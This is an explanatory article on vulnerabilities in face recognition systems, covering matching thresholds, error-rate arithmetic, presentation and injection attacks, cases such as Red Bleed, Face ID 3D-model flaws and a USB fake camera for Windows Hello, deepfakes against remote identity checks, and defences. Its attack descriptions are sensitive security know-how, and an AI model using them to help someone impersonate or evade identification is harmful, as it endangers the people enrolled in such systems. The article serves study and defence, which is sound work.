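# Vulnerabilities of face recognition systems: how they work, how they are reported and how they are fixed

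## How face recognition works and where it can be attacked

Face recognition is the automated recognition of people from images of their faces. It is a form of biometrics, the measurement of bodily and behavioural traits to tell individuals apart, and it shares most of its design with fingerprint, iris and voice recognition. Phones use it to unlock, banks to open accounts for customers they never meet, border authorities to compare travellers with their passports, and police forces to search video footage for a suspect. A face is an awkward credential because anyone can see it and its owner cannot change it after someone has copied it. Europol's *Biometric vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey by the European Union's police agency, gives both as reasons to protect stored biometric data well.

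A face recognition system starts with enrolment, when it records a reference image of a known person. It then does one of two jobs. In verification (one-to-one, or 1:1), someone claims an identity, and the system compares a new image, the probe, with the reference for that identity. A border gate does this when it compares a traveller with their passport photograph. In identification (one-to-many, or 1:N), nobody claims an identity, and the system searches a gallery of enrolled people for a match to the probe. According to Busch's *Challenges for Automated Face Recognition Systems*, the largest galleries hold billions of references.

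### From the camera to the decision

When a bank customer who enrolled last year holds up her phone to log in, the camera captures an image of her face. A turned head, poor light or a broad smile lowers the similarity between two pictures of the same person, so many systems check the picture's quality before they use it. Busch describes a standard, ISO/IEC 29794-5, that rates a face image from 0 to 100 by how useful it will be for recognition.

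The next step is presentation attack detection, also called liveness detection, which judges whether a live, genuine face is in front of the camera or only a photograph, a screen or a mask. Not every system has this step, and Busch thought in 2024 that too few did. Software then finds the face in the frame, which is called detection. In the next step, alignment, it locates landmarks such as the eyes and the corners of the mouth, then rotates, scales and crops the picture so that the landmarks always fall in the same places.

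A neural network called the feature extractor converts the aligned picture into a fixed-length list of numbers, typically a few hundred, known as the face template or embedding. Training teaches the network to place pictures of the same person close together and pictures of different people further apart, so a template works like a position on a map with several hundred dimensions. No single number in it represents the width of the nose, for example. The template the bank stored at enrolment and the one produced at login will almost never be identical, because no two pictures are, so the system can't require an exact match as it would for a password. Researchers have rebuilt recognisable faces from templates, so the conversion does not keep the face secret.

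The system therefore has to measure how close the two templates are. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is the cosine of the angle between the templates *a* and *b* when they are treated as arrows from a common origin (Kim, Paik and colleagues, 2026, *Breaking High Confidence*).

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖)

Here *a* · *b* is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and ‖*a*‖ is the length of the arrow, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1. Recent systems scale every template to length 1, so the denominator is 1. With three numbers instead of several hundred, an enrolled template (0.6, 0.8, 0) and a login template (0.8, 0.6, 0) give 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 = 0.96. A stranger's template (0, 0.6, 0.8) scores 0.48 against the same enrolled template.

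In the last step, the system compares the similarity with a threshold. If the bank has set the threshold at 0.7, the system accepts the customer and rejects the stranger. Some commercial services first convert the similarity into a confidence score. Amazon's Rekognition returns one between 0 and 100, using a formula that Amazon has not published.

### Thresholds, error rates and the size of the gallery

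A threshold *T* can fail in two directions, and each has its own error rate:

- False match rate, FMR(*T*) = different-person comparisons that score *T* or more ÷ all different-person comparisons
- False non-match rate, FNMR(*T*) = same-person comparisons that score below *T* ÷ all same-person comparisons

Raising *T* lowers the first and raises the second. As long as the two groups' scores overlap, no setting removes both errors, so the operator has to choose. *Biometrics 101* (Bolle, Connell and colleagues, 2002), a report from IBM's research laboratories, describes the choice as a compromise between security and convenience. A common yardstick for high-security verification is a false match rate of one in a million. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) reports one-to-one results at that rate in its continuing public test of face recognition algorithms.

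One in a million sounds strict, and for the bank's login it is: the system makes one comparison, and a random stranger has one chance in a million of passing. Now let the police search a gallery of a million people for someone who is not in it. The system makes a million comparisons, each with the same small chance of error, so the expected number of false matches is 1,000,000 × 0.000001 = 1. If the comparisons are independent, the chance of at least one false match is

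1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 1 − 1/*e* ≈ 0.63

or about 63%. A threshold that almost never fails in verification thus points to an innocent person in most searches of this kind. To bring the chance down to one search in a thousand, the operator would need a false match rate of about one in a billion, which means a higher threshold and more missed matches among people who really are in the gallery. Small galleries do not escape the problem if enough people walk past the camera. An airport that checks 10,000 passengers a day against a watch-list of 1,000 names makes ten million comparisons, and at one in a million it should expect ten false alarms daily.

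The independence assumption may not hold. Some faces resemble many others, so false matches may cluster in a few searches, leaving more of the other searches with none. The expected count of one requires only that the average rate be right for that gallery, but the 63% also requires independence. NIST also tracks how false alarms vary with sex and region of birth, which a single average does not show.

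Because gallery size matters so much, identification has its own error rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for people outside the gallery that still return a match. NIST (2021) writes it as a function of the number of people enrolled and the threshold. The false negative identification rate is the share of searches for enrolled people that fail to find them. NIST separates automated uses, such as aircraft boarding, where a threshold has to keep false positives rare, from police investigations after an event. In an investigation, the threshold can be zero, and a person examines the system's ranked list of candidates.

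By these measures the best algorithms are very accurate. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a false negative identification rate of 0.15% for an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC, at a false positive identification rate of 0.001. At that setting, the algorithm misses 15 of every 10,000 searches for people who are enrolled and raises a false alarm in one of every 1,000 searches for people who are not. In August 2026 IDEMIA Public Security (2026) announced that its identification errors in NIST's visa and border test had fallen by more than 40% from its 2025 entry, and that it ranked first in searches of a gallery of 12 million people. Both claims come from the company's own announcement, though NIST ran the test.

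These numbers all come from tests on ordinary people who are not trying to fool the system. *Biometrics system security* (Adler, 2007) describes the false accept rate, which is closely related to the false match rate, as a measure of how well a system resists "zero-effort" attackers. An attacker who makes an effort looks for the rare inputs that score high instead of picking a face at random, and a false match rate measured on random pairs does not show how hard those inputs are to find.

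Kim and colleagues computed face images intended to pass as particular enrolled people, using at most 100 similarity scores per target. Between 33% and 89% of attempts succeeded against several openly available models set to a false match rate of one in a million. A random stranger would pass at that setting about once in a million tries, so even the lowest success rate was more than 300,000 times higher. Against Amazon Rekognition, at the confidence threshold of 99 that Amazon recommends for law enforcement, 92.8% of attempts succeeded on a standard set of photographs. The experiment tested only the comparison step, and an attacker at a border gate would also have to get past the camera and the check for a live face. Still, it shows that a strict threshold does not prove that a system can resist attack.

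### What attackers want and what they can reach

An attacker may want to be accepted as somebody else (impersonation), to avoid being recognised as himself (evasion), or to get data out of the system, such as stored templates or the faces they represent (extraction). Impersonation requires a false match and evasion requires a false non-match, so changing the threshold to make one harder makes the other easier. For example, a fugitive on a watch-list evades recognition if his score falls below the threshold, which is easier when the threshold is higher. Extraction does not require a recognition error, since an attacker can copy the database of a system that recognises everyone correctly. Europol warns that data stolen from one system may be used to attack another.

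Serratosa (2020), in *Security in biometric systems*, adds denial of service, which is often a step towards one of the other aims. If the system stops working, the operator may replace it with a guard, who could be easier to fool. He also includes bribery and coercion, where a legitimate user presents a genuine face, so the technology has nothing false to detect.

An attacker's options depend on what he can see. With white-box access he knows the whole model, including its internal parameters, and can calculate how each change to a picture will alter the template. With black-box access he sees only outputs. A template reveals the most, a similarity score shows how close an attempt came, and a yes or no reveals the least. The number of queries an attack needs also matters, because a service can limit how often anyone may query it. Such limits can stop most of the earlier score-based attacks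 that Kim and colleagues reviewed, which needed between 4,000 and 300,000 queries, but an attack that needs 100 is much harder to stop this way.

### The eight points of attack

Ratha, Connell and Bolle (2001) of IBM mapped the weak points in the processing chain in *Enhancing security and privacy in biometrics-based authentication systems*, and the field still uses their map. Their example was fingerprints, but the layout fits faces equally well. A sensor feeds a feature extractor, which feeds a matcher. The matcher also draws on a database of templates and sends its result to the application, such as a bank's login page. The weak points are the four components (sensor, extractor, matcher and database) and the four channels that link them to each other and to the application. The map has no separate component for the live-face check, which belongs beside the sensor. Backdoors, adversarial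 patterns and the rebuilding of faces by neural networks became research subjects later, and each belongs with the component it acts on.

| Point | Attack | What is lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sensor | Presentation attack: a photograph, video or mask before the camera. Also make-up, or a worn adversarial pattern computed to mislead the model | Assurance that the camera sees a live, unaltered face |
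| 2. Channel from sensor to feature extractor | Injection attack: false or replayed images enter behind the camera, including adversarial images altered digitally | Assurance that the image came from the camera |
| 3. Feature extractor | Malicious software swaps the template; a backdoor in the model responds to a hidden trigger; model inversion recovers training faces | Correct templates; privacy of the people in the training data |
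| 4. Channel from feature extractor to matcher | Interception or replacement of the fresh template | Integrity of the comparison; with template inversion, an image that matches the stolen template |
| 5. Matcher | Malicious software forces a high or low score; an attacker uses returned scores to work towards a matching face | A truthful score; a likeness of the enrolled person |
| 6. Template database | Theft, alteration, addition or deletion of templates | Confidentiality of everyone enrolled; the link between a name and a face |
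| 7. Channel from database to matcher | Interception or replacement of a stored template in transit | The same, for the person concerned |
| 8. Channel from matcher to application | Replacement of the final yes or no | The value of every earlier safeguard |

Two kinds of attack happen before this chain runs. One is the morph, a photograph blended from two people's faces so that both match it. Busch treats it as an attack on enrolment. Most countries let passport applicants supply their own printed photograph, so an applicant can submit a blend of himself and an accomplice. Both can then travel on one passport even if all eight points work as intended. The other is poisoning, which means tampering with the data used to train the feature extractor. IBM's researchers soon added enrolment to the list. In 2002, Bolle and colleagues listed eleven points, including the enrolment centre and the application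 itself. They also renumbered the points, so in their version the matcher's output is point 6 and the database is point 10.

Some of these points are open to far more attackers than others. Galbally (2022), in *Evaluation of direct attacks to fingerprint verification systems*, separates direct attacks, which happen at the sensor, from indirect attacks at the other seven points. Indirect attacks require some knowledge of how the system works inside and, in most cases, physical access to its components. The difficulty also depends on how the designer divides the system between machines. According to Serratosa, an attack on the channel at point 2 or point 4 is very difficult when both ends are in one device, but feasible and dangerous when the template has to cross an insecure network to a distant matcher.

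Supervision also affects how easy an attack is. An attacker has time to make many attempts at an unsupervised remote login, whereas a guard at an airport gate may notice a mask. Bolle and colleagues concluded that the greatest overall threat was an attacker presenting fake or previously recorded biometrics, physically or electronically, which ranks points 1 and 2 above the others. *Exploring the Security of Mobile Face Recognition* (2025), a survey of attacks and defences, is consistent with this judgement and finds smartphone systems vulnerable both to false faces shown to the camera and to digital attacks.

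## Fake faces shown to the camera

In a presentation attack, the camera works correctly but records a false scene. The attacker holds up a photograph or screen, wears a mask, or alters his own face. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a NIST report (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023), follows the international standard ISO/IEC 30107 in defining the attack as presenting an object or human features to the sensor in a way "intended to interfere with system policy".

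A stricter match threshold makes the system less likely to accept an impostor who shows his own unaltered face, but it will not reliably keep out a photograph of the real customer. The photograph's template lies close to the one the bank stored. Presentation attack detection (PAD) is meant to stop such photographs.

A person may also use the same methods to evade recognition, for example by wearing a mask to avoid a watch-list match or to enrol a second time under another name. Ngan and colleagues count every successful impersonation as an evasion too, because the attacker no longer looks like himself. Computed patterns on glasses or skin are also shown to the camera, but they exploit errors in the recognition model, so they belong with adversarial images.

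### What a fake face gives away

A printed photograph has the texture of paper and ink rather than skin, and it doesn't blink. When a living person turns her head, her nose shifts further across the picture than her ears do, because it is closer to the camera. A photograph is flat, so when it is tilted, all its points move as parts of one plane. Reflections also help reveal a print, since a glossy sheet reflects a lamp as a single patch, while a face has highlights on the nose and forehead and shadows beside them.

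A replayed video includes the blinking and changes of expression that a still photo lacks. However, the screen is flat and emits its own light, so the face on it does not respond to the lighting in the room as skin would. The camera may also pick up the screen's pixel grid or frame. A mask has real depth and moves with the wearer's head, so its material is the main clue. Silicone and resin scatter light differently from skin, and a mask may hide the slight change of colour that each heartbeat causes in a face.

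Early detectors measured such cues with hand-designed formulas, according to *Red Bleed* (Hu, Wang and Chang, 2025). Some formulas compared each pixel with its neighbours to describe texture. Others tracked how points moved from frame to frame, or looked for the pulse in the colour of the skin. Neural networks that learn their own cues have largely replaced these formulas. According to the same paper, researchers have usually treated three-dimensional masks as a lesser threat because the material makes the texture of the face look wrong.

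### How detectors look for it

The cheapest detectors use software and one ordinary colour camera. Developers train a neural network on many pictures of real and fake faces so that it can tell them apart. If the training data has only the labels "real" and "fake", the network often relies on superficial cues such as the edge of a screen. Developers therefore train it on harder tasks, such as estimating the depth or the reflections at each point of the picture. This method suits a passport office that receives photographs from shops whose cameras it does not control. It works only if the fake leaves some trace in a normal picture and the training data contained something similar.

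Near-infrared detectors light the face with a lamp just beyond the visible range and record it with a matching camera. The picture looks much the same in a dark room as in a bright one. Ordinary screens emit almost no near-infrared light, so they look black to the camera and can't be used to show it a fake face. This protects against video attacks only as long as attackers have no display that works in near-infrared.

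Depth sensors measure shape. In structured light, a projector casts a known pattern onto the face, a camera records how far each part of the pattern has shifted, and software calculates distance from those shifts. A time-of-flight sensor measures how long light takes to return. Apple's Face ID, the face login on iPhones and iPads, uses a projected pattern. CITeR (2025), an American research centre for identification technology, quotes Apple's account of two further precautions: the phone takes its flat images and depth readings in random order, and each device projects its own pattern. A recording from another phone or another moment should therefore not match. To be effective, a depth-based detector must also reject objects that have the right shape.

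Challenge-response systems set a new random challenge, so an old recording cannot contain the right response. In a voluntary challenge, the user blinks, smiles or speaks random words on request. In an involuntary one, the camera may check that the face reflects random colours flashed by the screen, or that the pupils react to changing light. A person in a mask can still turn his head when asked, so the protection depends on whether the fake can produce the response that the challenge requires. The industry calls systems that ask the user to do something "active" and the rest "passive", although CITeR notes that the ISO standard does not define active PAD.

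### Measuring the detector and the whole system

Part 3 of the standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, gives testers a common set of measures. It uses "bona fide" for a presentation by a genuine user who is not trying to deceive the system.

- Attack presentation classification error rate, APCER = attacks that the detector takes for genuine faces ÷ all attacks of that kind
- Bona fide presentation classification error rate, BPCER = genuine presentations that the detector takes for attacks ÷ all genuine presentations
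- Impostor attack presentation accept rate, IAPAR = impersonation attacks that the whole system accepts ÷ all impersonation attacks of that kind

Suppose a bank tests its login with 1,000 genuine presentations and 200 attempts by people wearing masks of enrolled customers. The detector wrongly rejects 20 of the genuine presentations, so BPCER is 20/1,000, or 2%. It lets through 10 of the masks, so APCER is 10/200, or 5%. The matcher then compares these 10 masks with the customers they imitate and rejects 2 because the likeness is too weak. The other 8 attempts succeed, so IAPAR is 8/200, or 4%. IAPAR is closer to the bank's actual risk because APCER measures only the detector.

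Testers need to calculate a separate miss rate for each kind of attack, because the overall rate depends on how many easy attacks they included. If the bank added 800 printed photographs to its test and the detector caught them all, the overall miss rate would fall to 10 in 1,000, or 1%, even though the masks would work as often as before.

A detector usually returns a score that is compared with a threshold, and setting this threshold involves the same kind of trade-off as setting the similarity threshold. Because attacks on most systems are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. If 10,000 people use a login in a day and 10 of them are attackers, a BPCER of 1% stops about 100 honest users. Even if the detector caught all 10 attackers, only about one alarm in eleven would be correct.

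### NIST's test of colour-camera software

Between January and February 2023, NIST accepted PAD algorithms from any developer. Ngan and colleagues tested 82 of them, from 45 developers, on stored photographs and videos. All 82 checked for impersonation, and 27 also checked for evasion. The test set contained about 20,000 attack attempts of nine kinds and about 21,000 genuine presentations. The algorithms received only ordinary colour images, so the results do not apply to systems that use infrared cameras or depth sensors, or that ask the user to respond to a challenge.

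Ngan and colleagues reported results for each algorithm at two settings. In the first, they fixed BPCER at 1% and recorded how many attacks got through, which suits a border gate that has to keep queues moving. In the second, they fixed APCER at 1% and recorded how many genuine users the algorithm stopped, which suits a bank more concerned about fraud than about customer complaints. The table gives the best result for each kind of impersonation in still images. Its last column gives the results from adding together the scores of four strong algorithms.

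| Attack | Images | Lowest APCER at BPCER 1% | Lowest BPCER at APCER 1% | Four algorithms combined, APCER at BPCER 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print or screen, edges and hands usually visible | 1,417 | 0% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Print or screen, edges and hands out of view | 1,417 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 207 | 0% | 0.03% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 1,119 | 7% | 6.9% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 619 | 13% | 20% | 10% |
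| Undisclosed type 7 | 4,573 | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.6% |

Four algorithms detected every photograph and screen whose edges were usually visible. Silicone masks also fooled few of the leading algorithms, but the finding of zero missed masks is based on only 207 images. If those images were independent, an algorithm with a true miss rate of 1.4% would still miss none of them about one time in twenty. Every algorithm had difficulty with Type 4 attacks, and limiting misses to 1% meant rejecting at least one in five genuine users.

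Evasion was harder to detect than impersonation. On the same type 4 images, the best evasion detector missed 62% at a BPCER of 1%, compared with 13% for the best impersonation detector. For silicone masks, the lowest miss rate was 5% for evasion and zero for impersonation. Some algorithms that performed both tasks had different error rates on identical attacks, which Ngan and colleagues took as a sign that developers had built each function for particular kinds of attack.

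Combining algorithms helped a great deal with some attacks. The four together missed 0.4% of type 1 attacks, while the best single algorithm missed 7%. This may be because one algorithm can detect a cue that another misses. But the researchers picked algorithms that had already done well in the same test, so the gain could be smaller on new images.

Results on video were mixed. An algorithm from the company STCON missed 9% of attacks on stills but 3% on videos of the same events, while one of Kakao Brain's missed 1% on stills and 4% on videos. Differences of this size are weak evidence because there were only 79 impersonation videos, so one missed attack changes the rate by more than a percentage point. A first check of false alarms by race and sex found differences within individual algorithms but no group that did worse across all of them.

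These figures describe the software of early 2023. In April 2025, NIST planned to restart the test with new datasets in the second half of that year, with an emphasis on BPCER. The US Department of Homeland Security has tested complete products, including active ones. In its earlier demonstration, both active and passive systems could be effective but stopped too many genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

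A later Homeland Security test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally, covered 6 active and 12 passive systems. An active system made by Identy.io had the lowest APCER, 0%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. Products varied widely, so this one score does not show that active systems are better in general. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* rated the state of PAD well below that of face matching.

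### Red Bleed and the near-infrared display

Windows Hello, Microsoft's face login for computers, shows the risk of relying on a fake being impossible to make. A typical module has a near-infrared lamp, a near-infrared camera and a colour camera. By default, the software used only the infrared picture. Hu and colleagues at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore confirmed this by showing that the login still worked with the colour camera covered.

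Hu and colleagues adapted a liquid crystal display to show near-infrared pictures for under 400 dollars. Such a display controls how much light from a source behind it passes through each point, and this principle is not limited to visible light. The designers of the face recognition systems had reason to think infrared video was safe, because no company had a motive to sell a screen whose picture people cannot see.

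They then recruited 22 volunteers from seven countries, aged from their twenties to their sixties. Each volunteer enrolled in Windows Hello and let the researchers record a few seconds of near-infrared video of their face. The team played the recordings to camera modules from HP, Dell and Lenovo, making 20 attempts for each person on each module. All 1,320 attempts unlocked the computer. A still infrared photograph did not work, probably because Microsoft had responded to earlier photograph attacks by checking for change over time, which a video contains.

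The attack was less reliable with low-quality recordings. In an earlier test using video from a low-resolution camera, only 55% of attempts on the Lenovo module succeeded. The attacker also needs physical access to the computer and a near-infrared recording of a well-lit, frontal face, and such a recording is hard to make in secret. Ordinary colour video is much easier to find, in social media posts or online meetings, so the researchers tried to convert it to near-infrared.

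Hu and colleagues trained a generative model on a public database of 725 people photographed in both colour and near-infrared, and added a few matching pairs of images of each target. With nine pairs per target, the synthetic video unlocked the HP module in 97.73% of attempts. They give 97.93% in their introduction, but they report 10 failures in 440 attempts (22 × 20), which is a success rate of 97.73%. All 10 failures involved one volunteer, a white American. The researchers suspect that the database had prepared the model poorly for this volunteer's face, because almost everyone in it is from Asia.

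With a single pair of images, the success rate dropped to 61.25%. This figure must come from a different number of attempts than 440, because 61.25% of 440 is 269.5. Even this lower rate means that one infrared image of the victim, together with colour pictures, can be enough. The model did not work well without any infrared image of the target, so the experiment does not show that an attacker could break in with photographs from social media alone. Hu and colleagues expect that a larger training set would remove this requirement, but they did not test this.

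The attack failed when Windows Hello's enhanced anti-spoofing setting was on. This setting also uses the colour camera and requires a good visible-light picture of the face, which the infrared display did not provide. It makes the login slower and less reliable in poor light, and users can no longer keep a shutter closed over the colour camera. These drawbacks help explain why a manufacturer might leave it off by default. Microsoft issued a fix for the default setting in April 2025.

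Depth sensing would also stop the attack, because it can detect that the screen is flat. A pattern projected onto the screen falls evenly on the glass, whatever face is displayed. Two cameras side by side can also show that the nose and ears are at the same depth. Hu and colleagues list Face ID and other three-dimensional systems among those that Red Bleed cannot break, but their reported experiments covered only Windows Hello.

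### A three-dimensional model and Face ID

A model with the shape of the owner's head can get past a check that stops a flat display. In September 2021 Apple fixed a flaw of this kind in Face ID, listed as CVE-2021-30863 in CVE, the international catalogue of known software and hardware vulnerabilities. According to the official record, MITRE's *CVE-2021-30863* (2021), a three-dimensional model built to look like the enrolled user "may be able to authenticate via Face ID". Sophos' *iOS 15 includes Face ID fix for security bypass using 3D models* (2021) singled out this fix from a list that also included fixes for far more powerful attacks on the phone's software.

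Apple credited Wish Wu of Ant-financial Light-Year Security Lab with discovering the Face ID vulnerability, according to iMore's *Apple says it has improved Face ID security with iOS and iPadOS*. It affected devices from the iPhone X to the iPhone 12, as well as several iPad Pro models. *CVE-2021-30863* (2021), an entry from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates its severity as medium, at 6.8 out of 10.

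In its description, Apple does not say how often the model worked, how many faces Wu tried or how accurate the likeness had to be. The case therefore proves only that a model could sometimes pass, much less than the 22-person Red Bleed experiment established about Windows Hello. Apple's repair in iOS 15 improved the anti-spoofing models without changing the sensors. So the phones were already collecting enough information to detect fakes better, and the weakness lay at least partly in how the software processed it.

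Apple had to correct how Face ID judges three-dimensional fakes twice in about two years. OffSeq's *CVE-2023-41069*, an entry from a vulnerability-tracking service, describes another three-dimensional model that may pass Face ID, in nearly the same words as the earlier description. Apple fixed this one in iOS 17. The new model may have been better than Wu's, or it may have exploited a gap that the first fix left open.

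### Attacks the detector has not seen

Red Bleed and the Face ID models were both fakes that the detectors in use could not reliably reject. Developers cannot train on every future fake, so a detector's value depends partly on how well it handles kinds of attack it was not trained on. Hu and colleagues, reviewing research up to 2025, write that detectors often do well on the image collection they were trained on but worse on images from elsewhere. The reviewers attribute this to overfitting, in which a network learns peculiarities of its training images that do not hold in general. Researchers have responded with domain adaptation, which adjusts a detector to new cameras, rooms or groups of people but requires some examples of the new conditions.

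NIST tested algorithms on two equally large sets of images of prints and screens. The wider view shows the edges of the object and the attacker's hands, and the close view doesn't. At a BPCER of 1%, an algorithm from Alice Biometrics missed none of the attacks in the wider view. In the close view it ranked outside the top ten, so it missed at least about 6%, the tenth-best result. Idemia's best algorithm went from missing none to missing 2.8%, and one of Aware's evasion detectors went from 8% to 31%. The fake faces were no more lifelike in the close view, but the algorithms could no longer use the edges and hands, which an attacker can hide by moving nearer to the camera.

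The undisclosed attacks in the same test are weaker evidence than they seem. NIST kept the kinds of attack secret during the test to discourage developers from tuning their software to them, and later named only those that several developers had detected well. The unnamed kinds therefore have high error rates partly because of how NIST selected them. Every attack in the test was also already public, and developers were free to train on it. A direct measurement would require training a detector without one kind of attack and then counting how many examples of it the detector missed. NIST could not do this because other people had trained the software.

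Red Bleed comes closer to such a measurement for a product in use. The product's designers had excluded moving infrared pictures from the threats they expected, and its default detector stopped none of the 1,320 attempts. Hu and colleagues point out that most published work on PAD concerns visible light, which leaves little training data for recognising infrared replays. They suggest that developers study the small differences between a live infrared face and a replayed one.

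A developer who adds a different kind of sensor does not have to predict the next fake as exactly. If a system checks both infrared and colour, a display must produce a convincing face in both at the same time, and this combination defeated Red Bleed. But Hu and colleagues describe an earlier attack, Hua-pi, that supplied colour, infrared and depth information together and got past the anti-spoofing part of a face login. Its infrared component was a printed photograph, and they judge that it would fail against systems that check for movement in infrared, as Windows Hello does.

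## Injected video and morphed photographs

An infrared lamp or depth sensor protects a login only if the image the system checks came from the device's camera. An injection attack bypasses that camera. The European specification CEN/TS 18099, set out in iTeh Standards' *Biometric data injection attack detection*, defines the attack as replacing the sample a user gave at the capture device with another before feature extraction. A common method uses a virtual camera, a program that appears to the system as a camera but delivers video the attacker supplies.

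A laboratory that tests PAD holds photographs, screens and masks up to the sensor. Its results are weak evidence of how well a system resists injection, because an injected video has no paper texture, screen grid or visible edge to detect. Good PAD may even encourage injection. Kévin Carta of the testing company CLR Labs explained in Biometric Update's *Vote begins on biometric injection attack standard* that the best detectors easily recognise a screen, so attackers look for a way around the camera. PAD software that examines the picture itself can still catch some injected fakes, and the European specification allows it as one defence.

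### Injection and deepfakes

A deepfake is a picture or video that a neural network has generated or altered to show a person doing something they did not do. Face swapping puts the victim's face on another person's moving head, and face reenactment animates a photograph of the victim with another person's movements. An attacker can play a deepfake on a tablet in front of a real camera, which is a presentation attack. An attacker can also inject a genuine recording of the victim, which a deepfake detector would correctly classify as not synthetic. The international standards body ISO has a project on testing deepfake detection, ISO/IEC 26655, separate from its work on injection.

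Remote identity checks are exposed to the two in combination. *Robust Deepfake Detection for Electronic Know Your Customer Systems Using Registered Images* (2025) models such a check as two functions. Face verification, FV, compares the photograph *x* on an identity document with the face in a video *V*. Liveness detection, LD, judges whether *V* shows a live person. The system accepts the applicant if

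FV(*x*, *V*) = Verified and LD(*V*) = Detected

Neither face verification nor liveness detection checks where the video came from, so an attacker who has the victim's document can pass both with a deepfake generated from its photograph in real time. The deepfake passes face verification because its face resembles the victim's, and liveness detection because it can reproduce any movement the system requires.

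### A USB device that posed as a camera

Windows Hello had a flaw of this kind, CVE-2021-34466, until July 2021. Omer Tsarfati of the security company CyberArk found that a custom USB device could pose as a camera and send the computer an infrared picture of its owner. Tsarfati (2023) explains in *Bypassing Windows Hello Without Masks or Plastic Surgery* that CyberArk studied the product because it was so widely used. Microsoft put its use at 85% of Windows 10 users, although that figure includes people who log in with a PIN or a fingerprint.

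Windows Hello also expected a colour picture, but the picture's content did not matter. Tsarfati sent frames of the cartoon character SpongeBob and the login still worked, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2021). Windows would normally have refused a still image, but it checked infrared input less strictly than colour input, according to The Record's *Windows Hello bypassed using infrared image* (2021). In the Red Bleed attack, researchers put a false picture in front of a genuine camera, whereas Tsarfati replaced the camera and so did not need a display that works in infrared.

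The attacker needed physical access to the victim's computer and an infrared picture of the victim. Tsarfati demonstrated the bypass with a picture of himself and said little about how an attacker would obtain someone else's. Microsoft's advisory, *Windows Hello Security Feature Bypass Vulnerability* (2021), lists no known cases of exploitation and rates exploitation "less likely".

CyberArk reported the flaw in March 2021 and Microsoft released a fix on 13 July. According to Microsoft's *KB5005478—Windows Hello CVE-2021-34466* (2021), the update limits face login to trusted cameras. Existing users had to confirm their PIN once, and for new users Windows trusts the camera they enrolled with. An optional setting blocks all external cameras. Insinuator's *Windows Hello for Business*, a security research blog post, mentions only this setting as a mitigation, but Microsoft describes it as an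 addition to the main fix. A list of trusted cameras works only if another device cannot imitate one of them. Microsoft also offers Enhanced Sign-in Security, which needs specialised hardware, drivers and firmware, and says that computers with it switched on were already protected.

### Deepfakes against remote identity checks

At the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March 2026, Jake Moore of the security company ESET described opening a real bank account for a person who did not exist. He made a doctored identity document and injected a generated video to pass the liveness check, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*. He then closed the account and told the bank how he had done it. ESET's own site, WeLiveSecurity, says the bank has since blocked that method.

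In another test, Moore had himself added to a face recognition watch-list at Waterloo Station in London. He walked through the station while software replaced his face in the camera feed with that of the actor Tom Cruise, and the system did not flag him. This was evasion by injection, which a passer-by could not carry out without access to the feed.

Both demonstrations show that an attack can work, but not how often, because neither published account gives the number of attempts, a failure rate or results for a second bank. In the bank test, Moore did not impersonate a real customer. He supplied an invented document and face, so the matcher only had to find that his two pictures agreed. His wider claim, that blinking and head-turning challenges no longer offer meaningful protection, needs evidence from repeated trials.

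Li, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing is Living?*, ran such trials on commercial services from six large Chinese vendors, which they did not name, using a testing framework they built called LiveBugger. The services accept a picture or video over the internet and return a result, so the researchers could submit files directly without showing anything to a camera. They assumed that the attacker had one photograph of the victim and no knowledge of the vendor's software. An attempt counted as successful only if it passed the liveness check, the face match and, where the vendor had one, the deepfake check.

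| Type of check | What the user supplies | Success of the deepfakes |
|---|---|---|
| Image | One photograph | 56% and 78% at two vendors, over 95% at two others |
| Silent video | A short clip, with no task | Best method over 40% at every vendor tested, and over 90% at one |
| Voice | A clip of the user reading random digits | Over 60% at one vendor; 0% at another that matched lips to sound, until the fakes had matching lip movements |
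| Action | A clip of random head or face movements | Up to 80% |

Random digits and movements added little protection because the vendors checked them poorly. One vendor advertised lip-reading but accepted a video in which the lips did not move. None of the six vendors checked whether each frame followed smoothly from the last, so the researchers could join ready-made clips of each movement in the order requested.

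The same services stopped nearly all ordinary presentation attacks, so good PAD results did not mean a service could stop deepfakes submitted as files. A German vendor had passed tests at two levels of the PAD standard, ISO/IEC 30107-3, but deepfakes passed its silent check in 84% of attempts and its action check in 82%.

These rates are hard to interpret without the rates for genuine users. At one Chinese vendor, only 25% of genuine silent clips passed every step. Its deepfake check accepted 37% of genuine clips but about 60% of those made by the best face-swapping method. The genuine clips came from a research collection, so real customers may do better, but a detector that accepts fakes more often than real faces is relying on something other than the difference between them.

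Li and colleagues also replaced the camera stream in four widely used apps, using consenting volunteers' accounts, and got past all four. They told the vendors, who acknowledged the findings, and one said it had joined a deepfake detection project. The services and the deepfakes both date from 2022 or earlier, so the percentages are historical.

### Defences against injection

The most direct defence is to prove where the video came from. An authenticated camera signs its pictures with a secret key stored in its hardware, and the server rejects any without a valid signature. In device attestation, a protected part of a phone signs a statement about the state of the phone and its software, which can reveal a modified system that might hide a virtual camera. In July 2026, experts quoted in Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* thought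 signing in the camera's firmware was technically possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Many webcams and built-in cameras lack such protection, so a bank that required it would turn away their owners.

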